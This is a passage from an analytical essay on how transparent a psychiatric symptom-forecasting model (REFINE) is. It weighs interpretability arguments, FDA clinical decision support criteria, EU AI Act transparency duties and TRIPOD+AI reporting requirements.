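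Pretrained models for tables may widen the gap. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new dataset without further training, and it beat tuned boosted trees on benchmark tables of up to 10,000 rows. Many clinical datasets are that small, but the benchmarks came from many fields, so they don't show how much a psychiatric clinic would gain. Strobl allows any nonlinear learner as REFINE's preprocessor, so an analyst could use such a network there without changing the decoder.

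Even a simple model can be more complex than necessary for forecasting single items. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a learned model with a simpler method for forecasting 45 items of a daily clinical assessment. The simpler method copies each item's last value, with an extra rule for the eight items that record whether an organ problem is acute or new. The learned model did better on 9 items, worse on 16 and the same on 20.

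Copying did well partly because many items rarely change. For chronic conditions, fewer than 0.5% of values changed from one day to the next. For a standardised item with a correlation of r between visits, copying the old score gives a mean squared error of 2(1 − r), and the best linear forecast gives 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.9, the errors are 0.20 and 0.19, so a model hardly helps. At 0.5, they are 1.00 and 0.75, and copying is no better than forecasting the average for everyone. Depression items during treatment are probably closer to the second case, which leaves a model more room to improve on copying.

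*Computational network models for forecasting and control of mental health trajectories* also provides evidence for nonlinear models in mental health. It compares several methods on data from 145 people in three 40-day trials. Nonlinear neural networks forecast people's repeated self-reports more accurately than linear network models did. However, the neural networks learned from weeks of each person's reports, while REFINE has a single questionnaire.

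Rudin is probably right that developers should try a readable model first. But the falls study and the self-report trials are reasons to doubt that a readable model will always match a complex one, and a developer can't know in advance whether it will on her dataset. Rudin's weaker rule is therefore easier to defend.

### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations but draw a different conclusion. They doubt that current methods can help a doctor decide whether to trust a prediction about one patient. They would rather developers validate their models rigorously, on patients from the original hospitals and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explanations.

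Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* the same year. They say a post hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better, as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

REFINE's decoder is a global explanation, so the criticism of single-patient explanations doesn't apply to it directly. It could still give false reassurance, because a psychiatrist could easily mistake the matrix for an explanation of the whole model. REFINE also isn't ready for use by Ghassemi and colleagues' standard, because Strobl tested it only on held-out patients from the same cohorts, though a developer could test it on other cohorts without publishing its coefficients.

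Validation only finds errors that make predictions wrong in the test data. The pneumonia model could pass external validation in ten hospitals if all of them gave asthmatic patients extra care. A randomised trial of the model in use might detect the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it.

This is a good argument for additive models, in which a doctor can see the asthma term beforehand, but a weak one for REFINE, whose decoder would have no such term.

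### Transparency for a stated purpose

Rizzo and colleagues place all models on a continuum of transparency instead of dividing them into interpretable models and black boxes. They also think that even the most accurate black box needs some method of explanation before deployment, because it may have learned the wrong features.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability by comparing two ways of reaching a conclusion. In the first, a person translates the model's inputs into her own terms and reasons from them to a conclusion. In the second, she runs the model and translates its output. The model is interpretable to her if both ways always lead to the same conclusion, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some inputs.

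Checking every possible input is infeasible, so Barbiero and colleagues allow a model to be checked through intermediate features instead, under two main conditions. Once the features are known, the raw inputs must add no information about the outcome. The features' names must also be accurate, so that whatever the model counts as "red" is red.

REFINE meets the first condition because its forecast depends only on the stabilised items, but it can fail the second. The patient in the two-item example reported average energy but had a stabilised energy score one standard deviation towards low energy. A psychiatrist who translated that score as "this patient has low energy" would be wrong. She could avoid the error by translating it as "patients who answer like this tend to report low energy later", but she would then be reading the score as a forecast instead of a symptom.

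A hospital can also start from the purpose of the explanation, which may be to find out why a model fails rather than to persuade a doctor about a particular patient. CLP Magazine describes researchers who trained neural networks on X-rays and found that accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. Saliency maps and other methods then helped them find out why by showing which parts of the images the networks relied on.

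How useful REFINE's decoder is depends on the purpose:

- To compare how symptoms are related in two groups of patients, researchers can use the decoder, preferably together with B.
- To debug the model, an analyst needs to examine the forest, because a shortcut can enter there without changing the decoder.
- To contest a forecast, a patient who ticked the wrong box needs someone to correct the answer and rerun the model. That works with any black box.

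The main objection to partial transparency is that people won't stick to the stated purpose. If a research group publishes a decoder so that others can compare cohorts, a psychiatrist may look up "low energy" in it during an appointment. Because the row has a familiar name, she may not realize that the number applies to something other than what the name suggests. A developer who wants credit for partial transparency should therefore state what the matrix can be used for and test whether it works for that purpose, for example by planting a fault and checking whether the matrix reveals it.

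### The American test of independent review

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), list the four criteria that Congress set in 2016:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
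2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion isn't illegal. It remains a device, and the FDA can regulate it as one.

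The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The 2022 version called for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Under the new version, a description of the developer's general approach is enough.

REFINE uses symptoms, age and sex, so it should meet the first two criteria. The third is less certain, because the FDA distinguishes supporting a decision from giving a specific output. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include an estimate of the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant. A forecast of insomnia at week eight looks similar, though this is an inference.

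The fourth criterion matters most here. The table lists what the FDA recommends that developers provide. The right-hand column, also an inference, applies these recommendations to REFINE.

| What the FDA recommends | Does the decoder provide it? |
|---|---|
| The intended users and patients | No |
| The inputs, and how to obtain them | No, it leaves out age and sex |
| A plain-language account of the method | Only for the second stage |
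| The training data and the validation results | No |
| Relevant information about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | No, it is the same for everyone |

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't properly disclose its inputs, give enough detail about its development and validation data, or show which key variables influenced the recommendation. Software whose developer published only REFINE's matrix would probably fail for the same reasons.

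The developer wouldn't necessarily have to publish every tree in the forest. The FDA asks for a plain-language description whether or not the software is proprietary, and it warns against overloading the user with information. A paragraph about the forest, a report on its validation and a short list of the answers that most affected each forecast might be enough. A boosted-tree model with SHAP values could supply the same, so the decoder probably gives REFINE no advantage under this test.

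Another of the FDA's examples, software for patients with chronic lung disease, suggests a better way to explain REFINE. The software compares each patient's walking with that of similar people in its database. REFINE's forest already gives more weight to training patients whose answers resemble the new patient's. Using only this first stage, a clinic could show what happened to the most heavily weighted patients, for instance that 14 of 20 still had severe insomnia at week eight (an invented figure). A psychiatrist would understand that immediately.

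The criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, and the experiments give little reason to assume that clinicians will use the information well. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests.

### The European transparency duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. A forecasting tool for psychiatrists would probably count as high-risk, because the category includes medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

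These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it probably applies to medical devices.

The coefficient matrix would probably not satisfy the duty by itself, and the provider might not need it. The model outputs a forecast, such as 2.4 for insomnia at week eight. To interpret it, a psychiatrist needs information that the decoder doesn't contain: what the scale means, how far off such forecasts usually are, and for which patients they are less accurate.

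Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, describing the system's logic, its main design choices and how they prepared the data. REFINE's forest does most of the forecasting, so the documentation would have to describe it, even if the provider called it preprocessing. The public wouldn't necessarily see this documentation.

Rudin complained that an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, did not make clear whether the explanations it called for had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The AI Act's duty leaves a similar gap. A provider could supply a faithful matrix for the linear decoder and let the hospital assume it explained the whole system.

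### What authors should report about preprocessing

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline from Collins and colleagues, has no legal force, but it covers preprocessing more directly than the FDA's fourth criterion. Under the guideline, authors should describe how they prepared the data and transformed the predictors, along with every step in building the model. They should also provide the full model in a form others can use to make predictions for new patients, such as a formula, code or an online interface.

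The decoder fails that last requirement. Someone who had only the decoder might multiply it by the raw answers of the patient who scored 2 for sad mood and 0 for low energy. They would forecast mood at 3.33 × 2 = 6.7 standard deviations above average, when the model's actual forecast is 0.8. For energy, they would get −3.3 instead of 0.4.

An online interface would meet TRIPOD+AI's requirement without letting anyone see inside the model. TRIPOD+AI is closer on this point to Ghassemi and colleagues than to Rudin, because it ensures that others can test the model even if they can't inspect it.

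Strobl has published R code for REFINE, so researchers can train their own version. To test his version on new patients, they would also need his trained forests. Releasing those could be difficult, because a saved forest can reveal information about the patients it was trained on, and Strobl obtained his data under data use agreements. Letting researchers query the forests through an interface instead would reduce that risk.

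TRIPOD+AI also includes an item on whether authors prepared the data in a similar way for different social groups. This item is awkward for REFINE because its preprocessor takes age and sex as inputs. A 70-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man could give the same 16 answers and get different stabilised scores for suicidal thoughts. The difference might be justified if the same answer predicts different things in the two groups, or it might reflect the small number of older patients in the training data. Authors could show whose answers the model alters most by reporting the average change from raw to stabilised score for each item, separately by sex and age group.
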